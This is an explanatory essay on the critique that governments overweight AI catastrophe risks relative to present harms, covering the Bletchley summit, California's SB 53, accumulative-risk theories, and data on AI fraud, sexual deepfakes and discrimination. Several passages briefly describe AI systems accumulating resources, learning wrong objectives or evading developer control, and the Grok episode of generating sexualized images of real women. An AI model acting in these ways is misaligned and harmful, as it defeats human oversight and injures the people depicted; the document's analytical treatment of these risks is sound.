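# The present-harms critique of how governments rank AI catastrophe risks

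## What governments rank and who objects

The present-harms critique is an objection to how governments rank the dangers of artificial intelligence. Official assessments, laws and testing programs give special weight to a few very large dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Researchers who study bias and surveillance, along with trade unions and human rights groups, object that this emphasis neglects people whom AI is already hurting, such as victims of fraud and sexual deepfakes, people denied a loan or benefit by a biased program, and workers managed or fired by software. The dispute reached governments in 2023, around a summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park.

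Most official risk work since then has been about general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can do many kinds of tasks. A large language model, for instance, can write code, translate a contract and answer medical questions. Governments often call the most capable of these models "frontier AI". Narrow AI is built for one job, such as scoring loan applications, and much of the harm that critics point to comes from it.

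CBRN is shorthand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm above a very high threshold, such as mass death or billions of dollars in losses, though the threshold differs between sources. Existential risk covers only human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, so an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Critics often object to the word "existential" when the policy they are criticizing concerns catastrophe, but a reason to think extinction is unlikely is not necessarily a reason to think a crippling cyberattack is unlikely. Present harm is harm that AI systems in use today are documented to cause or help cause. It can overlap with the official list, since criminals already use AI in cyberattacks.

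### How an official ranking shows itself

An official ranking is the order of importance that a government or intergovernmental body gives to AI risks. Hardly any government publishes one as a numbered list, so outsiders have to infer the order from what officials assess, regulate and pay people to test.

Assessments can rank risks by choosing which to cover as well as by ordering them. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review advised by more than 30 countries and international organizations, covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the first edition's treatment of bias and privacy. By contrast, the United Nations scientific panel (2026) set out its preliminary findings in July 2026 in seven domains, with security in one and human rights in another. Legislators rank risks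 when they attach duties to only some of them, as California did in SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and as the European Union did in the Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act. Institutes rank risks through their remits. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government, has staff for only some harms.

The weakness of this kind of inference is that a body may leave out a harm because it thinks the harm is minor or because it thinks the harm is somebody else's job. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to the Bletchley meeting, gave the second reason. The summit would focus on loss of control and on misuse, with biological and cyber attacks as the leading examples of misuse. Misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were "best addressed" in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe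 and in each country's domestic policy. Officials added that they did not mean to minimize those risks. This division of labor was real only if the other forums then did the work.

One British document did explicitly rank AI risks. In late October 2023, the week before the summit, ministers released three papers on AI risk. One of them, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments. It sorted the risks of generative AI, which creates new text, images, sound or video, into three overlapping domains and compared them. According to the paper, digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images were the likeliest to occur by 2025 and would also do the most damage. The threat to politics and society would grow until it was "as significant as digital risks", and physical risks would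 "likely rise" as AI entered infrastructure and buildings.

This looks like a gift to the critics, since fraud and abuse images stand in the top group for likelihood and for impact alike. The usual case for putting catastrophe first concedes that it is less likely and rests on its greater impact. But the wording supports less than a quick reading suggests:

- The ordering applies to domains. Cyberattacks, a fixture of every official catastrophe list, share the top group with fraud, so the paper does not put present harms above catastrophic ones.
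- Instruction in making chemical, biological and radiological weapons comes last among the specific risks described, but those items carry no numbers, and the heading over them calls them all "most significant". The better evidence for a low placing is a separate judgment that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks. On the scale printed in the paper, that phrase means a probability of 95 to 100%.
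- The forecast covered about 18 months and excluded military uses. A short horizon favors harms already under way. Loss of control does not appear as a risk of its own.
- Discriminatory systems get a phrase, under insecure use, and workers get nothing. On half of the critics' agenda the paper is no help to them.

Politicians presented the risks in a different order. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which introduced the papers on October 26, Rishi Sunak (2023), the prime minister, began with chemical and biological weapons and then turned to terrorism. He next listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the things criminals might do, and built up to the chance that humanity might lose control of AI altogether. A speech need not follow the order of importance, and Sunak called loss of control the most unlikely case, not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now". Still, the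 summit's agenda was closer to the speech than to the intelligence-based paper, since it named biological attack and loss of control but not fraud.

### Two research communities

The people who argue about this ranking come mostly from two fields that rely on different kinds of evidence. AI ethics researchers study the harm that deployed AI does to people and groups, including bias, surveillance and labor conditions. They typically use sociotechnical audits, which examine the outputs of a system already in use and the institution around it to find out whom the system fails. *Gender Shades*, a well-known 2018 example by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, compared how accurately commercial programs classified the gender of faces across skin types and sexes. The field's evidence consists of error rates, case files and testimony, all concerning things that have already happened.

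Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent very large harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Its main method is red-teaming, in which researchers try to get a model to do damage, for example by explaining how to synthesize a dangerous chemical. It also relies on arguments about systems that do not exist yet. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) lays out the standard one. On this argument, more capable systems will pursue goals for longer periods without supervision. Because resources are useful for almost any goal, such systems will tend to accumulate them, which will put them in conflict with people. Laboratory cases in which a trained system learned the wrong objective give the argument some support. All this evidence concerns what a system could do or might come to do, so an auditor can fairly call it indirect. Red-teamers can fairly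 reply that an audit will never find a disaster before it happens.

The second field is usually called "AI safety", but people dispute what the term should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should mean any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy as much as work on bioterrorism. They observe that many people in the field would accept that definition if asked, yet talk and organize as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. They think where the boundary is drawn helps determine whom governments treat as experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, has also said that the term can reasonably include poor labor practices and market concentration.

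Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. They classed 2,959 papers as purely ethics, 2,874 as purely safety and only 609 as a mix of the two. About 83% of co-authorships stayed within one field, and a few well-connected people accounted for most of the links between the fields. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers counted as "mixed", a label that required only one paper matching a keyword from the other field's list. Many researchers therefore seem to touch both subjects, but far fewer collaborate across the two fields.

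Some prominent people do cross this divide. The UK government (2023) listed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking inflated claims about AI, and Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on loss of control, among the external experts who reviewed the main British discussion paper before the summit.

### How the dispute reached governments in 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release added that the harm AI was already doing also had to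 be addressed, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. The signed sentence included none of this, but it spread more widely than the rest of the release. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in full five months later.

*Nature* published an editorial in June against talk of an AI doomsday. In July Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticized "frontier model" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. His remark appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

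On October 30, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: the TUC, a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed it, as did other large union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported that the American federation AFL-CIO represents 12.5 million workers and the International Trade Union Confederation 191 million. These figures overlap, and they don't show what the members thought about AI.

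The signatories complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, when people were already losing jobs "by algorithm", facing unfair profiling when they applied for loans, and living under biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They also wrote that the communities and workers most affected had been pushed to the margins, while the companies that build frontier systems were helping to write the rules for those systems. They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for those communities and for a wider range of experts, at the summit and in the work to follow. They thought tackling present problems would "lay the foundations" for managing later ones, and they did not ask the government to give up on future risks.

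The complaint about attendance was largely fair. The government capped the meeting at around 100 participants, although it had held a roundtable with civil society groups and four public partner events beforehand. A few critics attended, and on November 1 they issued a statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). It was more concrete than the open letter. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing law against AI harms, require independent testing at every stage, create liability and means of redress, and give regulators power to impose sanctions. They included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so support for acting on present harms came from both camps.

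Amnesty International had meanwhile issued a similar but sharper statement. Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithmic accountability, warned against letting talk of existential threats guide the summit "at the expense of" people whose rights AI was already damaging. Sunak's speech had praised AI in the public sector and mentioned a clampdown on benefit fraud. Satija responded by citing the Dutch tax authority, which had used a discriminatory system to detect fraudulent child-benefit claims. Amnesty had investigated the system in 2021, and victims were still waiting for redress. Satija said an agenda that passed over such cases "clearly favours" the technology industry's interests.

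The same day in London, Kamala Harris, the US vice president, raised the critics' concern in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" It is not existential in the technical sense, but Harris was questioning whether that sense should guide what governments care about. She argued that AI safety should cover the full spectrum, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

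### The critique as four claims

Speeches and open letters run several claims together, and these need different kinds of evidence. Companies may benefit from fear of a danger that is perfectly real. A speculative risk may take nothing from anyone if the money spent on it would never have gone to fighting discrimination. Taken apart, the critique comes to this:

1. The definition of catastrophe is skewed. It picks out sudden disasters and passes over harm that reaches people one at a time, however many people that comes to. Harris's question points this way.
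2. The risks that governments favor are speculative, while the neglected ones are documented. This is the open letter's contrast between remote risks and harms "felt in the here and now".
3. The emphasis on catastrophe diverts attention, money and legal effort from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and Amnesty's "at the expense of" is a compact version of it.
4. The emphasis serves particular interests, above all those of the large AI companies, which gain influence over the rules and postpone regulation of the products they already sell.

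## When a harm counts as catastrophic

The complaint that governments define catastrophe in a skewed way is easiest to test where a law sets numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, does this. Its definition determines which dangers the largest AI developers must assess, plan for and report to the state.

### The single-incident threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, meaning general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

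- It gives "expert-level assistance" to someone creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes fraud.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators also excluded falls in share prices from what counts as lost property, and exempted the lawful activity of the federal government.

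Suppose a frontier model running without supervision cheats 2 million people out of $1,000 each. Fraud is on the list, and the losses total $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold. But the harm doesn't count as catastrophic, because each theft is a separate incident and the largest cost only $1,000. If another unsupervised model attacks a payment network and does $1.1 billion of damage in one night, that harm does count, although the victims lost little more than half as much in total.

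In this example, a court might decide that one model running one scam had caused one incident, because the legislators did not define "single incident". The fraud and the cyberattack also count only if the model acts alone. If a criminal gang directs it, neither counts, however large the losses.

The numbers were negotiable. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50. SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, it covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage "from related incidents", so the fraud might have qualified.

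SB 53 gives no reason for its single-incident threshold, but the rest of the law suggests one. Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, developers must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Disaster planners care about the speed of a loss as well as its size, because hospitals, repair crews and insurers can absorb a loss spread over two years that would overwhelm them in one night. If two million frauds are spread over a year, banks have some time to refund customers and block the next payment. A single event is also easier to trace to a particular model.

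This law, however, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", and a single injury qualifies if a model has escaped control. Which harms the law covers therefore depends at least as much on its list of pathways to harm as on its size thresholds.

For the same reason, deleting the word "single" would extend the law to the fraud but to little else that critics care about. A sexual deepfake destroys no property and injures nobody in the legal sense, unless a court reads "serious injury" broadly. A loan program's bias is not one of the listed crimes, and the program is probably not a frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

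Legislators knew the bill left out harms that were already occurring. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and displaced workers among risks that had "already had real-world impacts", and put loss of human control among the "less-established" ones. It also listed labor and civil society groups among the bill's supporters, so at least some organizations on the critics' side evidently thought a narrow law on catastrophe was worth having.

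### Existential for whom

Harris's speech of November 1, 2023 was about what kind of loss counts. After asking about the man who loses his healthcare plan, she asked the same question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. In the White House transcript she also calls AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "profound" threats that "demand global action", so she was not dismissing the official list.

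Her examples rest on a morally important idea: how badly a harm hurts someone matters independently of how many others it hurts. The young father is no better off for being the only person the error harmed. A ranking based only on totals does not account for this.

Harris's question, however, would be useless as a definition of catastrophe. A car crash is existential for the driver who dies in it, and so is a cancer that a doctor misses. If the category includes every serious harm, officials can't use it to set priorities, because someone who can fund only one of ten programs will find that all ten qualify. Harris would probably have accepted this. She was proposing a scope for the term "AI safety", and an agency can have a broad remit and still rank what falls within it. But her embassy speech gave no ranking, only the instruction to "manage all these dangers", which doesn't help an official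 with a limited budget decide where to start.

Her examples do suggest a narrower change. Legislators could add wrongful imprisonment or the loss of medical coverage to death and serious injury, and keep the threshold at 50 people. A faulty update to a face-matching program that put 60 innocent people in jail would then legally count as a catastrophe, but a single wrongful arrest would not.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

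Harm also need not arrive all at once. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, brings it about. She quotes Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, who understands catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". California's threshold has the same shape at a far smaller size. Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, which develops in stages:

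1. Many AI systems, none of them superintelligent, cause local trouble, such as a flood of deepfakes, hacked household devices or jobs lost to software.
2. The trouble spreads along particular connections between economic, political and military systems. Lost jobs widen inequality, for instance, and inequality unsettles politics.
3. Disruptions amplify one another. One system's error becomes another system's input, or a disturbance loops back on itself, as when governments expand surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.
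4. Society loses its capacity to correct itself, so each new shock is more likely to make things worse.
5. An event that a healthier society would have survived triggers a collapse from which nobody can recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, attempts to restore order fail because of distrust, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

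This thought experiment supports the critics' case less than they might hope. The trigger is a cyberattack, which officials already put near the top of their lists, and AI-assisted bioweapons appear in the build-up. Discrimination is present but contributes little to the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. If her account is right, the same cyberattack will do far more damage to a society that other harms have already weakened. That is a good reason to reduce those harms, but only if the cyberattack is a serious danger too.

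She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing how a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but not that they end in collapse, since most societies recovered.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers have to show case by case that harms accumulate, and adding them up is not enough. Accumulation in Kasirzadeh's sense means that one harm makes the next one worse, and does so faster than courts, engineers and voters repair the damage. In *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023), Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues described how this might happen with discrimination. Suppose a biased sentencing program gives one group longer prison terms. People in that group then find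 it harder to rejoin society, more of them reoffend, and developers train the next program on those figures. The paper also includes a toy model in which bias is multiplied by β each round. With β at 1.05, bias grows by 63% over ten rounds, and with β at 0.95 it shrinks by 40%.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the rate is above or below 1. Bohdal and colleagues cite findings that models can amplify the bias in their training data, which makes a rate above 1 plausible for a single round. They did not measure the rate across successive generations of real systems, where audits and lawsuits push it down. Research on other harms is at a similar stage. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, describes "plausible routes" by which flattery, manipulation and lost privacy could build up through daily use of AI, even if no single conversation breaks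 a rule.

The best evidence that risk can build up slowly comes from banking. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how banks cut their cash reserves over decades. An overstretched bank could borrow from the others, so no single failure alarmed regulators until reserves across the system were too low to withstand a shock. Central banks have since relied heavily on stress tests, which estimate how a portfolio would fare in a sudden crisis. Vredenburgh thinks researchers still need to develop ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Until they do, accumulative risk is a credible hypothesis, but officials cannot easily rank it.

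Vredenburgh also identifies a problem with judging events one at a time. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Officials who apply the principle to one new AI system will approve it, because the added risk is tiny and the benefit is clear, but applying it to the whole series of systems may require them to stop. The principle does not specify which scope is right. She notes that decisive risks raise the same problem, because each slightly more capable model adds only a little to the chance of disaster. Anyone who worries about loss of control therefore also has reason to distrust a purely case-by-case test.

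The split between sudden and slow harms does not match the split between existential-risk and present-harms researchers. In a reply to Vredenburgh, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that AI systems might gather power slowly and then destroy humanity suddenly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on existential risk from incremental AI development, cites Kasirzadeh as related work. It also cites a 2002 taxonomy by Nick Bostrom, a prominent theorist of existential risk, that already included a slow "whimper". Cappelen and colleagues also argue that no definition of existential risk is uniquely correct, but that some are more useful for a given purpose. By that standard, a single-incident threshold is a sensible way to trigger an emergency report but a bad way to measure how much harm AI does.

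### Whose harm it is

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, object that the usefulness of a definition depends on who is using it. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the well-off white man as though he were all of humanity. Silva and Oduro think AI safety inherited this habit. In their account, the field counts as catastrophes the disasters that would reach him, so weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control define it. The harm that has built up for Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition is called "bias", and researchers publish on it elsewhere, a pattern Silva and Oduro document by counting conference papers. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" and has nothing to do with severity.

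Suddenness and the list of pathways explain SB 53's exclusions better than the identity of the victims does. The law never counts a fall in share prices, even though it hurts people who own shares, and it counts 51 deaths from a listed cause in any neighborhood, rich or poor. Silva and Oduro also repeat an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the intellectual roots of AI safety lie in eugenics. Even if that history is right, it doesn't affect whether an AI system can help someone make a pathogen.

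A rule that never mentions race can still affect racial groups unevenly. If the harm that AI does to Black communities is mostly slow, a threshold that excludes slow harm will leave out most of it, whatever the drafters intended. The dollar threshold does make the definition depend on who is harmed, because it counts the value of what they own. A disaster that destroys 1,200 houses worth $1 million each qualifies under California's definition, while one that destroys 1,200 houses worth $250,000 each comes to $300 million and doesn't qualify unless enough people are killed or hurt.

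Silva and Oduro also respond to the worry that a wider category would include every harm. Most of the safety frameworks that AI developers publish have no trigger for discrimination, but they found two exceptions. Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. The words "at scale" exclude single unfair decisions, so a developer can evidently list discrimination alongside weapons and still limit what the list covers.

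### Two hard cases

In a simplified version of the Dutch child-benefit scandal, a welfare algorithm wrongly orders 30,000 families to repay $40,000 each. The total is $1.2 billion, which is above California's threshold, and a court might treat it as a single incident because one agency ran one program. The case still wouldn't meet California's definition, because the software is not a frontier model and does none of the listed things. Under Harris's question the case counts, but so would one ruined family, so the question gives officials no reason to treat 30,000 as more urgent. For Kasirzadeh, the case matters insofar as it erodes trust in the state and brings a collapse closer. That may be true, but it is a strange main reason to care about families who have lost their savings. Silva and Oduro would rightly want to know which families the program picked out, because singling out a minority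 is a further wrong.

None of these definitions handles the case well, and officials may not need to call it a "catastrophe". They could compare it with other harms by the number of victims and how badly each one suffers, much as experts in a 2026 Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, placed AI risks on a common severity scale. The families lose something practical by falling outside the definition, because California ties its reporting duties to the word "catastrophe".

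Slow job loss is harder to classify. If AI costs 5 million workers $20,000 a year each, they lose $100 billion annually, a hundred times the threshold in SB 53. But there is no incident, lost wages are probably not property, and employers who automate usually break no law. Accumulative risk fits this case best, and *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it directly. It argues that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI feed polarization, which is likely to cascade into "catastrophic transitions". The paper compares this to the industrial revolution, but the comparison only partly supports its argument, since industrialization brought decades of misery and unrest but left most people's descendants far richer.

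Job loss also differs from fraud in that other people gain, through cheaper goods or new work. The gross figure of $100 billion therefore overstates the damage to society, even if it accurately measures the workers' losses. To call the result catastrophic, officials would need evidence that displaced workers were not recovering and that their losses were weakening something else, such as tax revenue or trust in elections. They would also have to decide in advance how much weakening was too much. Kasirzadeh leaves setting such thresholds to later work.

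## The harms critics say are neglected

Fraud, sexual deepfakes, discrimination and harm to workers all have real victims, some of whom have won money or rulings in court. But a documented case shows only that a harm happens. To compare it with other risks, officials would also need to know how often it happens and how much of it would have happened without AI, since fraud and discrimination existed long before computers.

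Who causes the harm also matters. Fraud and sexual deepfakes are crimes by offenders who deliberately use AI to rob or humiliate people. Discrimination and harm to workers mostly come from employers, police forces and government offices that use software for its intended purpose, often legally and without meaning to hurt anyone. Fraud victims usually find out eventually that their money is gone, but rejected job applicants don't find out that a program marked them down.

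### Fraud

AI helps fraudsters mainly by making familiar scams cheaper and more convincing. A language model can hold thousands of slightly different conversations, so one gang can target many victims at once. Voice-cloning programs let a caller sound like the victim's grandson or boss, and video generators can make a celebrity appear to recommend an investment. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

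In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam until a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million. It is fair to attribute most of that loss to AI, because the message alone had not convinced the employee.

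The most detailed official count of these harms is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labeled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million in losses (4.3% of all losses). Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

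The FBI's AI label can miss scams that used AI and include scams that didn't, because it means only that a complaint contains "a reference to artificial intelligence". Someone who chatted for weeks with a language model and took it for a person would not mention AI, so the FBI would miss the case. Someone who put money into a fictitious AI trading program probably would mention it, even if the scammer had used only a telephone. The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but most of those scammers may not have needed AI.

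The same tables allow a rough check on whether AI makes scams more lucrative. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of that difference is because investment scams, which involve large losses with or without AI, dominate the AI-related group. Within investment fraud the gap is proportionally smaller, with AI-related losses averaging about $145,000 and all losses $118,500. In romance scams, AI-related losses were lower than average, at $30,400 against $40,100. If AI has changed the business, it may have increased the number of attempts more than the amount taken from each victim.

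British police record much smaller sums. In the 2025–26 financial year, the City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, received 956 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 a year earlier. Losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. In a typical case, a victim saw a video of a celebrity endorsing an investment, paid in, watched fake profits accumulate on a website and paid in more. Some of the fivefold increase in reports may reflect publicity, since people can report AI only if they suspect a video is fake.

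For comparison, the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, puts all payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases. The police and the banks count differently and over different periods, but together their figures suggest that victims attribute less than 1% of the losses to AI. The American share is several times higher, probably more because the FBI's label is broad than because American criminals use AI more.

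The banks' figures show that British losses from CEO fraud and impersonation scams fell to record lows in 2025, even though cloned voices ought to help these scams most. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the fall to the industry's spending on prevention and to better-informed customers. AI may well have made impersonation easier while banks made it harder, in which case the loss figures show only the net effect. In a foreword to the same report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection, write that criminals use AI "to scale and refine attacks", but they do not estimate how many attacks involve AI.

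Analysts at the British government's National Assessment Centre likewise found that criminals were increasingly turning to generative AI. There is therefore little doubt that criminal use of AI is growing. About 4% of the losses that Americans report to the FBI have some connection with AI, though the true proportion could be much higher or lower. These recorded losses total $893 million a year, close to the $1 billion at which a single incident would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53. They also fall heavily on older people. Those over 60 filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost an average of $112,000 each, which a retired person has little chance of earning back.

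### Sexual deepfakes

An image generator can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic picture or video of that person naked or in a sexual scene. People made fake nudes with editing software for decades, but that took skill and time, and a "nudify" app requires neither. The images can harm the person shown even when everyone who sees them knows they are fake, as when a schoolgirl's classmates pass around a fake nude of her.

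The largest public episode began at the end of December 2025 on the social network X. Users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, would alter photographs of real people on request, and they had it put women into bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the women's own pictures. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, and several days later announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, had opened an investigation.

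The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and scaled up the result. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized. Because it did not look at the users' requests, it could not separate altered photos of real women from pictures of invented ones, or from pictures that people had requested of themselves. The number of sexualized images made without consent must be lower than 3 million, but nobody has established how much lower.

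Almost all of the harm in this episode is attributable to AI. Without Grok, very few of those users would have had the skill to make the images, and none could have made them in such numbers. The developer's choices mattered as much as the offenders' intentions, because the company released the feature without an effective block and was later able to restrict it. Grok is also a general-purpose system from a company that competes at the frontier, so this case does not fit the view that present harms come from narrow software and catastrophic ones from advanced models.

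The longest-running count of AI-generated child sexual abuse images comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts search for such material and have it removed. The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of videos rose much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). Analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category.

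These figures imply that the number of still images fell by roughly a third, if the foundation counted the same way in both years. The foundation counts what its analysts find, which depends on where they look and how long each item takes to assess, so the fall may not mean that offenders were making fewer images. By October 2026, the foundation was reporting that more AI-made abuse images had surfaced between January and June than in all of 2025.

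Under-18s in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* records 397 reports with suspected fakes in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. These numbers are far smaller than the Grok estimate, but they include only reports from children who knew about the image, knew about the service and were willing to ask for help.

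Surveys get closer to the number of victims. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without consent. In a country with 50 million adults, that rate would mean 1.1 million victims. But surveys are unreliable for rare events, because a few respondents who click carelessly or misread the question can double a rate this low. Surveys also miss victims who have never discovered the fakes of themselves, which lowers the figure. The same review includes a better-known statistic, that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. This describes what people use deepfakes for, not how many videos or victims there are.

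### Discrimination

Discrimination by software seldom involves anyone who intends harm, as the Arup fraudsters and the users who made fake nude images of strangers did. A program may learn from past decisions that were themselves biased, or its designers may give it a characteristic such as nationality to use. The program may also make more mistakes about some groups than others. The organization that uses it may not know about any of this.

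Amnesty used the Dutch childcare benefits scandal against the Bletchley agenda in 2023, and campaigners often present it as a story about an algorithm that ruined families. The tax authority did wrongly brand tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demand back sums that many could never pay, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. But several things went wrong, and only one of them was AI:

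- From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to score benefit applications. The model learned from earlier cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the model had picked them.
- A blacklist known as FSV held the names of about 270,000 people whom officials suspected of fraud, sometimes on very thin grounds. Staff filled in this database and consulted it. It did not learn or predict anything.
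- Investigators looking for organized fraud stopped payments to whole groups of parents, such as all the clients of one childminding agency. People chose these targets.
- Until 2019 officials and judges read the law as all or nothing, so that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could oblige a family to repay an entire year's benefit.

Accounts of the scandal often mention SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020, but it was a separate program. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality in the tax authority's risk model unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related misuse of nationality data. The model contributed to the discrimination, but some families were in trouble years before it existed, and others came under suspicion through the group investigations. The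 all-or-nothing rule did the most to ruin families who came under suspicion, and it would have done so however officials had chosen whom to check.

Wrongful arrests after face recognition also involve both software and human failure. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Police had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driver's license photo of Williams as a possible match. A security contractor who had seen the video, but not the theft, then picked him out of six photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would stop arresting people solely because of a face match.

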